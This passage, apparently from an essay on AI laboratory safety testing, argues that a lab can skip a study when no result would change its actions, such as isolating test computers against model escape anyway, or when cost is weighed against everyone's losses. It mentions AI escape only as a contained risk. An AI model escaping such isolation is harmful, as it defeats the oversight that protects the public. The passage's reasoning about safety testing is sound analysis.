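A study is also unnecessary if no result would change what the laboratory does. If it will isolate its test computers anyway, it doesn't have to estimate the probability of every kind of escape. And if no test it could run would answer a question, such as whether a model fails once in a trillion uses or once in a quadrillion, the laboratory would do more good by spending the money on limiting the damage from a failure.

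The cost of a test can also be a sufficient reason to skip it, but only if the laboratory counts everyone's losses and not just its own. In the example at the start of this section, a company that counted only its own losses would skip the $1 million test for any failure whose chance was below 1 in 10. If it also counted the public's losses, it could skip the test only when the chance was below 1 in 1,000.
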